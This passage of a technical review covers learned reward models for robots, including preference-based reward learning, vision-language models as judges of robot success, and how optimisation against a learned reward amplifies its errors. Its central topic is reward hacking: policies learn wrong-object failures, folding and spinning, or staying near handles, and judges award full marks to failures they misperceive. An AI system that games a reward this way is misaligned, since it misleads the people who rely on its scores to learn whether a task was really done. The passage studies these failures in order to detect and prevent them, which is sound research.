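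Feeding improved a lot, but a 67-fold increase in data did little for the other two tasks. The extra executions came from the same expert with the same kinds of random action, so they seldom showed a rapidly spinning arm. Similarly, another thousand comparisons between still water at the goal and ripples elsewhere would leave the credit evenly split between stillness and being at the goal.

Larger networks did not reliably help either. On the training data, a network with three layers of 256 units came closer to the true reward than a smaller network did (a distance of 0.210 versus 0.233 on EPIC, a standard measure). On the states that the trained policies visited, it was farther from the true reward than the smaller network (0.707 versus 0.598). Similarly, with Singh's learned simulators, the network that looked better in the easy test was worse where the policy trained.

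Itch scratching still failed after the team increased the data and the model size and removed the distractors. A valid scratch requires contact near the itch, some movement since the last contact and limited force, and the model's inputs contained enough information to determine all three. Itch scratching succeeded only after the team added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred. The network apparently learned to reward a few simple correlates because they were easier to learn than how several conditions combine.

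Random mistakes in the labels also made the policies much worse, although only about 3% of comparisons were wrong and the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. Timor and colleagues found that random reward noise averages out over many executions, but these mistakes enter before policy training starts. Once the reward model has fitted them, it distorts the reward in the same way on every later execution, so more practice can't average the distortion away.

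The team tried two ways to fix this, and both failed. First, they subtracted the estimated KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near the training data. Performance fell further, because the estimate came from a fixed classifier whose errors the policy could also exploit. Second, they collected comparisons that included the policy's own latest executions and updated the reward model, for 50 rounds of ten executions each. The policies still performed poorly. The team presents this test as preliminary, and a different schedule might have done better, but the result suggests that fresh comparisons don't automatically repair a reward.

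### Inspecting a learned reward

Since accuracy can mislead, it would help to find out what a reward model responds to before training a robot on it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made an early attempt in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They fitted each model directly to the true reward in recordings of an expert policy, which is easier than learning from preferences.

One model scored moves in a small grid where the agent earned 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. Gradients showed that the model's output depended almost entirely on the picture after the move, even though the agent hides the goal when it reaches it, so the goal's location is visible only in the picture before. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned to give 1 whenever no goal was visible, and tested this by editing pictures by hand. When they deleted the goal, the model gave a reward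 close to 1, though the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, it gave a reward close to 0 when the agent reached the first.

The rule fitted the expert's recordings because the goal disappeared from view only when the agent covered it. Many other things can hide a target from a robot's camera. A reward model with this rule would reward an arm for blocking the camera's view, as human evaluators did with OpenAI's hovering hand.

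A second model, for the video game Seaquest, relied mostly on the score on the screen. In another game, Breakout, the displayed score changes one step after the reward, too late to be useful, and the model followed the ball instead. Laboratory cameras can pick up similar giveaways, such as an indicator light or a person who reaches in to reset the scene after each success.

But a wrong rule doesn't always produce a bad policy. The grid agent trained on the "no goal visible" reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a grid with two goals. Gradients and edited pictures show when a reward will change, but not whether the change will alter the best behaviour. They are most useful for finding possible problems, which an engineer then has to test with a trained policy.

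### Comparisons that separate the features

The fix in the water example is to have a person compare a clip of the robot standing still away from the goal with a clip of it standing at the goal. The water is still in both clips, so the person's choice gives direct evidence about $w_g$. Such comparisons are hard to find without knowing in advance which features the model has confused.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed to invent the executions. Their method, ReQueST, uses a learned simulator to generate behaviour that the robot has never tried, and asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It looks for four kinds of execution:

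- those on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- those with the highest predicted reward, which may expose false positives
- those with the lowest predicted reward
- those least like any that the person has already labelled

In a simple navigation test, the agent trained near the goal and then started near a trap it had never encountered. Agents trained with feedback only on real executions from the training environment never reached the goal and fell into the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The researchers designed this test to require imagined states, and simulated users gave all the feedback. In a car-racing game, by contrast, ReQueST worked best when its imagined executions stayed realistic, partly because unrealistic ones can be hard for a person to judge.

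The water example shows why one kind of query isn't enough. Querying the behaviour with the highest predicted reward would show a robot at the goal, which would add no new information. Looking for disagreement between copies of the simple two-weight model wouldn't help either, because the penalty on squared weights would lead every copy to the same even split. Only a search for unfamiliar behaviour would be likely to produce a robot standing still in the wrong place. Neural networks that start from different random weights may disagree more, but this isn't guaranteed.

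A more recent method, *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), avoids this false agreement by keeping a range of possible weights. It draws a diverse sample from a probability distribution over the weights and computes the execution that would earn the most reward under each set. It then shows the person the pair of executions whose comparison should reduce the uncertainty most. If the sample includes the weights (4, 0) and (0, 4), the first produces a robot that goes to the goal, and the second a robot that stops at once. The person's choice between these two executions would largely decide between the two sets of weights.

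Sometimes no movement of the robot can separate two features. If the larger box on the table is always red, an arm can only choose between a large red box and a small blue one. Tung and colleagues therefore also let the program search over changes to the surroundings, such as the positions of objects or the type of terrain. They report that in tabletop handover and delivery tasks, their method learned more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods, and that participants in a user study found the comparisons less demanding. The method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features listed in advance. If the list omits a relevant feature, the method has the same problem as the feeding robot's reward model that had no information about the food.

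*PRIMT* (2025) uses a language model to edit the preferred execution in a comparison. In one example, the edit adds a brief hesitation before the robot grasps a cube and leaves the other steps unchanged. Any difference in preference must then come from the hesitation. Xu and colleagues similarly altered successful demonstrations to teach a learned simulator about failure.

### Reasons and separate representations

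A person who compares two executions usually knows why one is better, but their choice alone doesn't record the reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) added a short sentence giving the reason, such as "the cube is larger", to each comparison. A simulated arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for pushing and placing, and the test swapped these colours.

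Their method, ReCouPLe, works with vectors. A network turns each execution into a vector $\phi$, and a fixed language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$ and the task description into a vector $\theta$. The reward is $\phi \cdot \theta$. The program splits $\phi$ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

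Training requires the reward from $\phi_{\parallel}$ alone to explain the person's choice. In the stricter of two versions, it also penalises any difference between the two executions in the reward from $\phi_{\perp}$. Averaged over the four tasks, the models that used camera images ranked this share of comparisons correctly:

| Reward model | Same colours as in training | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
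| Separate model for each task | 95% | 32% |
| One model for all four tasks | 96% | 71% |
| One model, with reasons as an extra training target | 97% | 89% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 99% | 99% |

The separate models did worse than guessing after the swap, which means they had mostly learned colour. For pulling, accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. Training one model on tasks with opposite colours, without giving it any stated reasons, more than doubled average accuracy, so part of the benefit comes from varied data.

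Variety across tasks probably also matters for ReCouPLe itself. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could represent redness along the direction for "the cube is larger" and still satisfy every part of the training objective. This is much harder when the larger cube is red in one task and blue in the other, because both tasks share the same reason. The ordinary shared model can still rely on colour, by learning to prefer red when the description mentions picking and blue when it mentions placing.

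Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, using models that received the simulator's data instead of images. Going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task only marginally improved the methods other than ReCouPLe, as in the earlier Reacher results. ReCouPLe's accuracy on picking with swapped colours rose from 82% with 1,000 comparisons to 91% with 2,000. With reasons attached to only a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons, it still reached 78%, compared with 54% for an ordinary model. But a program wrote all the reasons, and they were always correct, whereas real people may give vague or mistaken ones. The team has also not tried the method on a physical robot.

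Another approach tries to separate relevant from irrelevant information without labels for either. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) developed it for language models. The network divides its internal description of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from the first alone. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the description to make that predictor fail.

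To test it, the team added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. An ordinary reward model then lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy on altered test answers, while theirs lost 1.7. That is a large improvement, but it was possible because the correlation was imperfect. If the program added the phrase independently to each answer, then in 36% of training pairs it appeared in both answers, in neither, or only in the rejected one. On those pairs, a model does better by using other features. When two features always agree, as in the water example, they predict preferences equally well, and no way of dividing the description can show which one people cared about.

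Few studies have tested these remedies on hardware. The closest case, *CUPID* (2025), is about choosing demonstrations for a robot to imitate. A physical robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with one background colour, and the policy learned this correlation. An existing method trained classifiers to tell failed states from successful ones, but they appeared to attribute failures to the stacked book when the white background was the cause. *CUPID* instead estimated how each demonstration affected the robot's results and removed those that caused the failures, mainly horizontal pulls in front of a white background. The robot then succeeded in 84% of trials.

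## Vision-language models as judges of robot success

The reward models for feeding and for sorting cubes had to learn from examples of those tasks. A *vision-language model* (VLM) can score a new task without anyone writing a formula or labeling examples for it. Its developers train it on huge collections of pictures and text, so it can answer questions about scenes it wasn't trained on. An engineer gives the model a video of the robot and an instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and asks how well the robot did.

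*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) surveys 114 methods that evaluate robots with VLMs or similar general-purpose models. The general training of these models does not determine which parts of a video will affect the score. When a robot opens a drawer, its gripper is usually at the handle, its arm has just pulled back and several seconds have passed. A judge could rely on any of these cues and be right most of the time.

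### What a judge receives and returns

Most judges receive the instruction and a selection of frames. Robometer, the reward model from the *CriticHack* drawer task, receives eight evenly spaced frames. In a 40-second execution, the frames are almost six seconds apart, so a robot could drop an object and pick it up again between two of them.

Robometer estimates progress at each frame as well as the probability of success, and it can compare two executions. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that grades a whole execution from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trains one that writes a short explanation at each time step, followed by a progress score from −100 to 100.

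| Output | Example | How training can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | Robometer | Give a reward of 1 if the probability passes a threshold |
| Grade for the whole execution | RoboReward | Give the grade as a single reward at the end |
| Progress at each moment | SOLE-R1, Robometer | Give a reward at every step |
| Preference between two executions | Robometer | Rank executions, or fit a reward function to the rankings |

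Progress scores give a robot something to learn from before its first success, but they also create more opportunities for error. Suppose a judge wrongly scores a gripper hovering beside a handle at 60% progress. If the reward at each step is the current progress, hovering for 100 steps earns 60. If the reward is only the change in progress, hovering earns 0.6 once, however long it lasts. Schroeder and colleagues tried a reward based on changes but found that the current score, scaled and limited to a fixed range, worked well enough.

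Lee and colleagues compared types of reward in three simulated tasks. They trained a VLM to predict either success or progress from videos, then trained policies on its predictions. Policies learned almost as well from predicted progress as from the true reward, but much worse from predicted success. Dividing progress into five grades made little difference, so the team chose grades, which people can assign more consistently than exact percentages.

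### Full marks for a toy above a towel

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a VLM that Google DeepMind trained on robot data, partly to estimate progress. Lee and colleagues asked it to grade videos of a physical arm from 1 to 5 and describe three of its mistakes:

- The arm failed to grasp the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave it 5.
- The arm pulled the drawer open, and the model gave it 2.
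- The arm was supposed to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. The last frame appears to show it still holding the toy above the towel, but the model gave it 5.

The team then asked the model to describe each video in detail. It identified the objects correctly, including a can labelled "Green Beans", but added events that had not happened. For the drawer that stayed closed, it described the fingers gripping the handle and dragging the box. For the monkey video, it described the gripper lowering the toy onto the towel. For the drawer that did open, its description ended before the grasp. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. The descriptions came from a separate request, so they don't prove how the model arrived at its grades.

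To find out how such errors affect training, the team improved an existing policy through practice on a physical arm, with rewards from three different sources. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per execution. The team then tested each policy 20 times per task:

| Source of reward | Toy onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before practice) | 5% | 10% |
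| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger version | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With Gemini's rewards, the robot gained only one success in 20 trials of the toy task. Some of the gap between RoboReward and the person may come from the type of reward, because the person gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while both models gave grades.

The two models rank in the same order by accuracy on 2,831 videos with human-checked grades, where RoboReward's average error was 0.67 grades and Gemini's was 0.91. But you can't tell from an average error which mistakes a judge makes. A judge that gives 5 instead of 1 in 10% of cases has an average error of 0.4, and so does a judge that is one grade off in 40% of cases. The first judge is much more dangerous because all its mistakes are false positives.

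The benchmark may also favour one of RoboReward's competitors, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 mini, which came second with an average error of 0.69. Lee and colleagues had used GPT-5 mini to help create the failure examples and to reject labels it classified as wrong. The people who checked the remaining labels could also see its explanations for accepting them.

### Rewards to exploit and rewards too weak to learn from

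Schroeder and colleagues tested their judges in a harder setting, where robots started with random movements and learned only from a judge's scores, without demonstrations or true rewards. The 40 tasks came from four simulated environments and a physical tabletop.

Policies reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the judge, on seven with GPT-5, and on five with Gemini. Robometer and RoboReward produced almost no success outside one simulated environment. RoboReward's good results on the physical arm are consistent with this, because the policy there already succeeded in 5 to 10% of attempts. A judge that grades only the end of an attempt does little to help a robot whose random movements almost never succeed.

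The team then compared *perceived success*, the highest progress a judge reported in an execution, with true success, the highest true reward, averaging both over executions. In reward hacking, perceived success is high but true success is low. Both are low in what the team calls signal-limited failure, where the judge correctly scores the robot as unsuccessful but its scores are too flat or noisy to guide it towards success. Reward hacking was the main problem for GPT-5 and the Gemini models, whereas most of SOLE-R1's failures were signal-limited.

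If predicted progress stays low in a training log, an engineer knows that something is wrong and can try demonstrations or more frequent scores. But high predicted progress could mean either real success or reward hacking, and the engineer needs an independent check to tell which. Because perceived success is based on the highest score, one badly misjudged frame can also make an execution look successful.

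Schroeder and colleagues watched 100 executions and assigned each failure to its main cause:

| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on appearances that suggest success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Perceived a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
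| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

Closeness to the goal may mislead a judge into rewarding a gripper for being near a handle or an object for lining up with a container. SOLE-R1 usually gave such states moderate scores, but even a moderate score can teach a robot to stay in them. The general-purpose models also mistook a blocked view for a lifted object, much as people misjudged OpenAI's hovering hand.

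SOLE-R1's developers made these classifications themselves, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro now have successors. Liang and colleagues later tested SOLE-R1 alongside newer models.

### Separating success from its usual cues

It is hard to tell from ordinary test videos what a judge relies on, because the cues and the outcome usually occur together. Liang and colleagues therefore built RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of physical robots following learned policies. It covers 52 tasks and five types of robot, and all the failures occurred naturally. Many videos show the same execution from another camera or with a narrower instruction, and the survey's counts imply fewer than 220 separate executions.

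Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of a task. A program turned those marks into a score that rises with achievements and falls when the robot loses one. The researchers also labelled whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task. They then assembled four groups of videos, called contrast suites, in which a familiar cue is present but the judge should withhold credit or admit that it cannot tell:

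| Suite | Misleading cue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action without effect | The robot makes the right motion | It wipes a table with an empty gripper |
| Broken constraint | It handles an object competently | It drops a product into the wrong basket |
| Lost achievement | It completed part of the task earlier | It knocks over the shelf that holds the books |
| Hidden outcome | The available view looks informative | A wrist camera faces a drawer front and misses the object inside |

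The 27 judges were 19 versions of specialised models, seven general-purpose VLMs, and Jev 1.14, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text.

The best judges were good at ranking whole executions. Across the 28 tasks where some executions got further than others, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete execution in 85% of cases, and Jev did so in 75%, compared with 44% for a random choice.

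They also kept the tenth of all executions with the highest final scores and counted how many were fully complete. Finally, they took 34 failed executions from the first two suites and checked how many scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task:

| Judge | Complete executions in the top tenth | Failures with a success-level score |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 100% | 9% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 90% | 3% |
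| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87% | 6% |
| VLAC-8B | 40% | 72% |

A random tenth of the executions would contain 47% complete ones, so VLAC-8B, a specialised judge, did no better than chance. RoboReward reached 93%. These results are useful for teams picking good executions for a policy to imitate, as *VLAW* did with its imagined executions. But one video is 3% of the 34 failures, so the differences among the best judges could easily be due to chance.

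Selecting only the highest scores also discards many successes. If 47 of 100 executions succeed and a team keeps ten, it loses at least 37 successes, even with a perfect judge. This matters little when a simulator can generate thousands more, but on a physical robot those successes took hours of practice. A lower threshold keeps more of them but admits more failures, and an engineer needs executions with known outcomes to choose the threshold.

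Liang and colleagues also cite *Good embodied reward models need bad behavior data*, a study on a physical robot by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy. According to the survey, learned reward models in that study gave too much reward to unsafe behaviour and to behaviour that only looked like the task, although human evaluators rejected both. A robot can behave unsafely and still achieve the requested outcome. If it slams a cup onto the correct shelf, it has followed the instruction, and a judge given only that instruction has no explicit criterion for penalising the slam.

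### Scores that follow the clock

Step-by-step scores were much less reliable than final ones. Liang and colleagues compared each judge's score from one second to the next with the task's actual state, over 17,381 changes. The state improved in about 90% of them and worsened in the rest, so overall accuracy is a poor measure, as it was for the memory card classifier. Detecting falls is more informative:

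| Judge | Share of real falls it detected | Share of its predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two moments at a time | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video at once | 24% | 74% |
| SOLE-R1 | 49% | 15% |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward, smaller version | 4% | 21% |

SOLE-R1 detected about half the falls, but it also predicted a fall in 31% of the moments when the task was advancing. A policy trained on such scores would often lose reward for a correct movement. RoboReward's score, by contrast, stayed the same in 73% of the changes, partly because five grades are too coarse to register small steps. It was still one of the best filters for whole executions, which is closer to what its developers designed it to do.

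Half of the falls in score in this test came from failed attempts. The scoring program gives temporary credit while a robot attempts something and withdraws it if the attempt fails. A judge that never gave this credit would miss the fall, but its scoring might still be sensible. Falls in which a robot undid something it had achieved are clearer evidence, but the test included only 66 of them, all from seven executions. Robometer detected 55% of them, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none.

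General-purpose VLMs had particular trouble detecting when a robot put an object in the wrong place. They often noticed dropped objects, but they were hardly more likely to lower their progress scores after a wrong placement than at any other time. In one video, the score from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose to full progress as the robot released a product into the wrong basket. Specialised judges responded more often, though none detected more than half of these errors. A judge can recognise a drop as a setback in any task, but it has to check a placement against the instruction to tell an error from a success. *CriticHack* found that training on a learned reward can increase this kind of error along with real success.

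Many scores also followed elapsed time. The researchers examined 131 executions that ended incomplete or lost progress. For 17 of the 27 judges, the score tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most of these executions. Developers encourage this when they label each frame of a demonstration with its position in the video, as they often do. That position usually approximates progress in a successful demonstration, but not when a robot is stuck against a cabinet.

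A popular test of progress scores has the same weakness. It measures how closely a judge's scores rise with time in successful videos. A program that uses only elapsed time gets a perfect 1.0 on this test. RoboReward reached 0.81, although it detected fewer falls than any other specialised judge.

### When the camera misses the outcome

A judge with a poor view should report that it can't tell. To test this, Liang and colleagues compared 347 videos with incomplete views to clearer views of the same executions. Of 26 judges, 24 predicted direction less accurately from the incomplete views. When a robot successfully put a bottle opener in a drawer, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which didn't show the inside of the drawer.

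When the outcome of an execution is out of view, a low score is safer than a false positive, but it teaches the policy to prefer successes that happen in view. The model therefore needs a separate label for these cases, which would let an engineer exclude them from training or check them by hand.

None of the 27 judges could abstain, partly because of how the researchers posed the question. When they showed a general-purpose VLM two moments, they instructed it to choose either "closer" or "further". The result therefore applies to the models as tested and may not hold for a VLM that is allowed to abstain.

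The wording and format of the questions also changed the VLMs' predictions for 22 videos with no useful evidence. When shown two moments at a time, six of the seven general-purpose VLMs predicted an improvement 55 to 99% of the time. When they received the whole video and could repeat the same score, they predicted an improvement at most 7% of the time. A robot rewarded through paired questions could therefore earn reward for activity that the camera doesn't show.

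More cameras helped some judges. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given two moments at a time, three synchronised views raised its combined score for detecting falls and avoiding false alarms from 0.35 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect. Several specialised judges with a separate input for each camera also improved. But when general-purpose VLMs were given the whole video, a majority vote over separate views worked better than giving them all the views together. Which camera came first also affected the specialised judges, so an engineer should keep the order fixed or test several orders.

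### Training judges on failures

Most collections of robot videos consist of successful demonstrations, which give a judge little training in telling an empty gripper from a full one. Lee and colleagues created failures from these videos in two ways. They kept a video but changed its instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a poor attempt to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short to create unfinished attempts. Another 7,337 training examples came from real policy tests with natural successes and failures.

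The team retrained the smaller version of RoboReward without some of this data and measured its average error in grades:

| Training data | All test videos | Real policy tests only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.45 | 0.80 |

The artificial failures greatly reduced the overall error but made no difference on real policy tests. Most of the other test videos contained failures made by the same methods, so some of the improvement may come from learning to recognise those methods. But natural failures from one type of robot were not enough for the wider test, which also included many other robots and scenes.

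Artificial failures also miss some of the ways robots really fail. Changing the instruction creates a mismatch between words and video, but the robot in the video still completes its original task. Shortening the video shows an unfinished task, but never a robot that finishes and then undoes its work. RoboReward failed to detect any lost achievements, which is consistent with this gap, although its coarse grades could also explain the result.

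Robometer learned from more than a million executions, including failed and mediocre ones, on 21 types of robot. That may help explain its strong results as a filter, but Liang and colleagues did not test this by retraining it without the failures. Schroeder and colleagues ran such a test on SOLE-R1, using failures simulated by inserting random movements into demonstrations. When they removed these and kept only demonstrations with some sections played backwards, reward hacking increased substantially. Removing the written explanations made the scores flatter and noisier, and robots found them harder to learn from.

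An engineer can also test a judge by rewording the instruction. "Open the drawer" and "pull the drawer out" should produce the same score for the same video. RoboRMBench, a benchmark in Liang and colleagues' survey, applies this test to 2,390 executions. The test is easy to run because the engineer doesn't need to know the correct score. If two equivalent instructions produce grades of 2 and 5, at least one grade must be wrong. But a judge can pass the test and still reward a failure, for example by giving a 5 under both wordings when the robot is holding a toy above a towel.

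## How optimisation amplifies reward errors

Engineers usually test a reward model on executions they already have. Training then changes which executions occur, so a mistake that had little effect in the test can affect most executions. Suppose a reward model scores executions from 0 to 1. In the test, it scores 999 of every 1,000 correctly but gives a 1 to the other, a kind of failure that should score 0, so its average error is 0.001. If a policy learns to produce only that failure, its observed reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

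Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. *CriticHack*, by Luo and colleagues, summarises the result as showing that a low prediction error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the true reward lost by using the trained policy instead of the best available one. In the example above, the error is 0.001 but the regret can be as high as 1. The simulated Reacher arm is another example, since it learned to fold and spin although its reward model was accurate on new comparisons.

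Even a small error in the reward can lead to a bad policy. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) gave a simple example in which maximising a reward that slightly conflates a goal with the steps towards it produces a policy that does badly at the goal. A reward model may also work well for one policy but fail for another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues examined failures that appear when a learned reward is used to train a new policy from a random starting point.

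### A formula for the shift

Many training methods include a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. Let $\pi_0$ be the distribution of executions that the starting policy produces, and $\pi$ the distribution after training. Training then looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. A high price keeps the policy near its starting behaviour, which researchers call weak optimisation, and a low price lets it pursue reward much further. If training could choose the probability of every execution $\tau$ freely, the best distribution would be

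$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's executions. To see why, rewrite the objective as $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$.

Training multiplies each execution's old probability by a factor that rises exponentially with its observed reward, which is called an *exponential tilt*. The true reward does not appear in this factor. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the observed reward as $\alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ measures real acceptability and $s$ is a spurious feature. The factor then splits into $e^{\alpha q/\beta}$ and $e^{(1-\alpha)s/\beta}$, and the second part favours executions with the spurious feature whether or not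 they succeed. The paper includes an example in which training lowers the true rate of acceptable results, even though the reward looks predictive in the training data.

Now group the executions by outcome. Let $p_0(c)$ be the starting share of outcome $c$, $\bar r_c$ its mean reward, and $\bar r$ the mean over all executions. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the new share is approximately

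$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right].$$

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward exceeds the overall mean. A failure can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores higher than the average attempt. That average is low if most of a robot's early attempts make no progress.

### The drawer task by hand

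Luo and colleagues applied this rule to the robot that has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot pulls it out by more than another 20 mm and fails to open the middle one, the execution is a *wrong-object failure*, meaning that the robot performed the right action on an object the instruction did not name. In 512 executions by a policy that had learned only from demonstrations, the outcomes and Robometer's mean scores were:

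| Outcome | Share of executions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 |
| Other failure | 68.7% | about 0.18 |

The overall mean is 0.32, so the rule predicts that successes and wrong-object failures will both increase. For a rough idea of how much, pretend that every execution receives exactly the mean score of its outcome. With $\beta = 0.5$, the tilt multiplies successes by 3.6, wrong-object failures by 3.4 and other failures by 1.4. Dividing by the total gives the new shares:

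| $\beta$ | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 15% | 0% |

This is a simplification, since real scores vary within each outcome and a robot can't move probability freely between executions. But it shows that Robometer's 0.03 higher score for successes barely separates the two outcomes until optimisation becomes extreme, and by then wrong-object failures have already peaked.

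### Success and failure rise together

The team then trained policies in simulation. Each training run used 5,040 executions, and a test on 512 more followed. Five runs used Robometer's score as the reward. Five control runs started from the same policy and used the simulator's own record of how far the middle drawer had opened. The team also tried RoboReward, and an online training recipe that Robometer's developers had published. These are the changes in percentage points:

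| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased both outcomes. Because the control runs had the same task, starting policy and learning algorithm, the reward is the only plausible cause of the difference. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results. The published recipe penalises the robot for every step and ends the execution once Robometer's probability of success passes 0.6. In drawer executions from a related experiment, the probability passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes, so the test often rewarded the robot for completing the wrong task.

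A second starting policy, which had already been trained with both reward models, showed a smaller effect in the same direction. The team matched executions before and after Robometer training. Among those that had been other failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Training had mostly taught the robot to do something with a drawer, without teaching it which drawer to use.

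The hand calculation comes close to the measured result only because $\beta = 0.5$ suits the example. Luo and colleagues predicted the changes more carefully by weighting each of the 512 starting executions by its own score, with $\beta$ set to match the rise in reward that training achieved. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2, while the measured rises over all eight Robometer runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For another reward, the same method predicted a gain of 33 points in success, but training produced 16. The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size, because it can only redistribute behaviour that the starting policy already shows. An exact match was also unlikely because the team's algorithm limited the size of each update instead of penalising the total distance from the starting policy.

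### Two reassuring measurements

A developer who watched only the success rate would have been satisfied with these runs. The reward model, Robometer, also did well on the usual test, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.850 on the starting policy's executions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

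Between successes and wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539. The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average:

$$0.850 \approx \frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914.$$

Of the 424 failures, 352 were not wrong-object failures but other kinds, such as a gripper never moving a drawer, and Robometer easily distinguished these from successes. With the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, wrong-object failures tended to score higher than successes. The AUROC for separating those two groups fell to 0.372, but the AUROC for separating all failures from successes was still 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring executions in that study, 13 were wrong-object failures.

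To find the cause, the team rescored the same images under different instructions. With "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell to almost zero. But with "open the top drawer", executions that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer's score therefore depends on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward made the same error. Subtracting the score for the wrong drawer's instruction from the score for the right drawer's doesn't help, because the difference ranks wrong-object failures above successes.

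### On a physical robot

The team next ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka arm, in front of a real cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each row covers 120 trials, and the rows for trained policies combine three training runs:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

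Robometer training nearly tripled wrong-object failures. The gap between the two rewards is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction is much better established than the size. All the learning took place in simulation, so the trials show that the behaviour carries over to hardware but don't test what would happen if a robot practised with rewards from a real camera. However, Robometer also favoured wrong-object failures when it scored videos of the untrained policy's trials, giving them an average of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials together.

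### What a failure competes with

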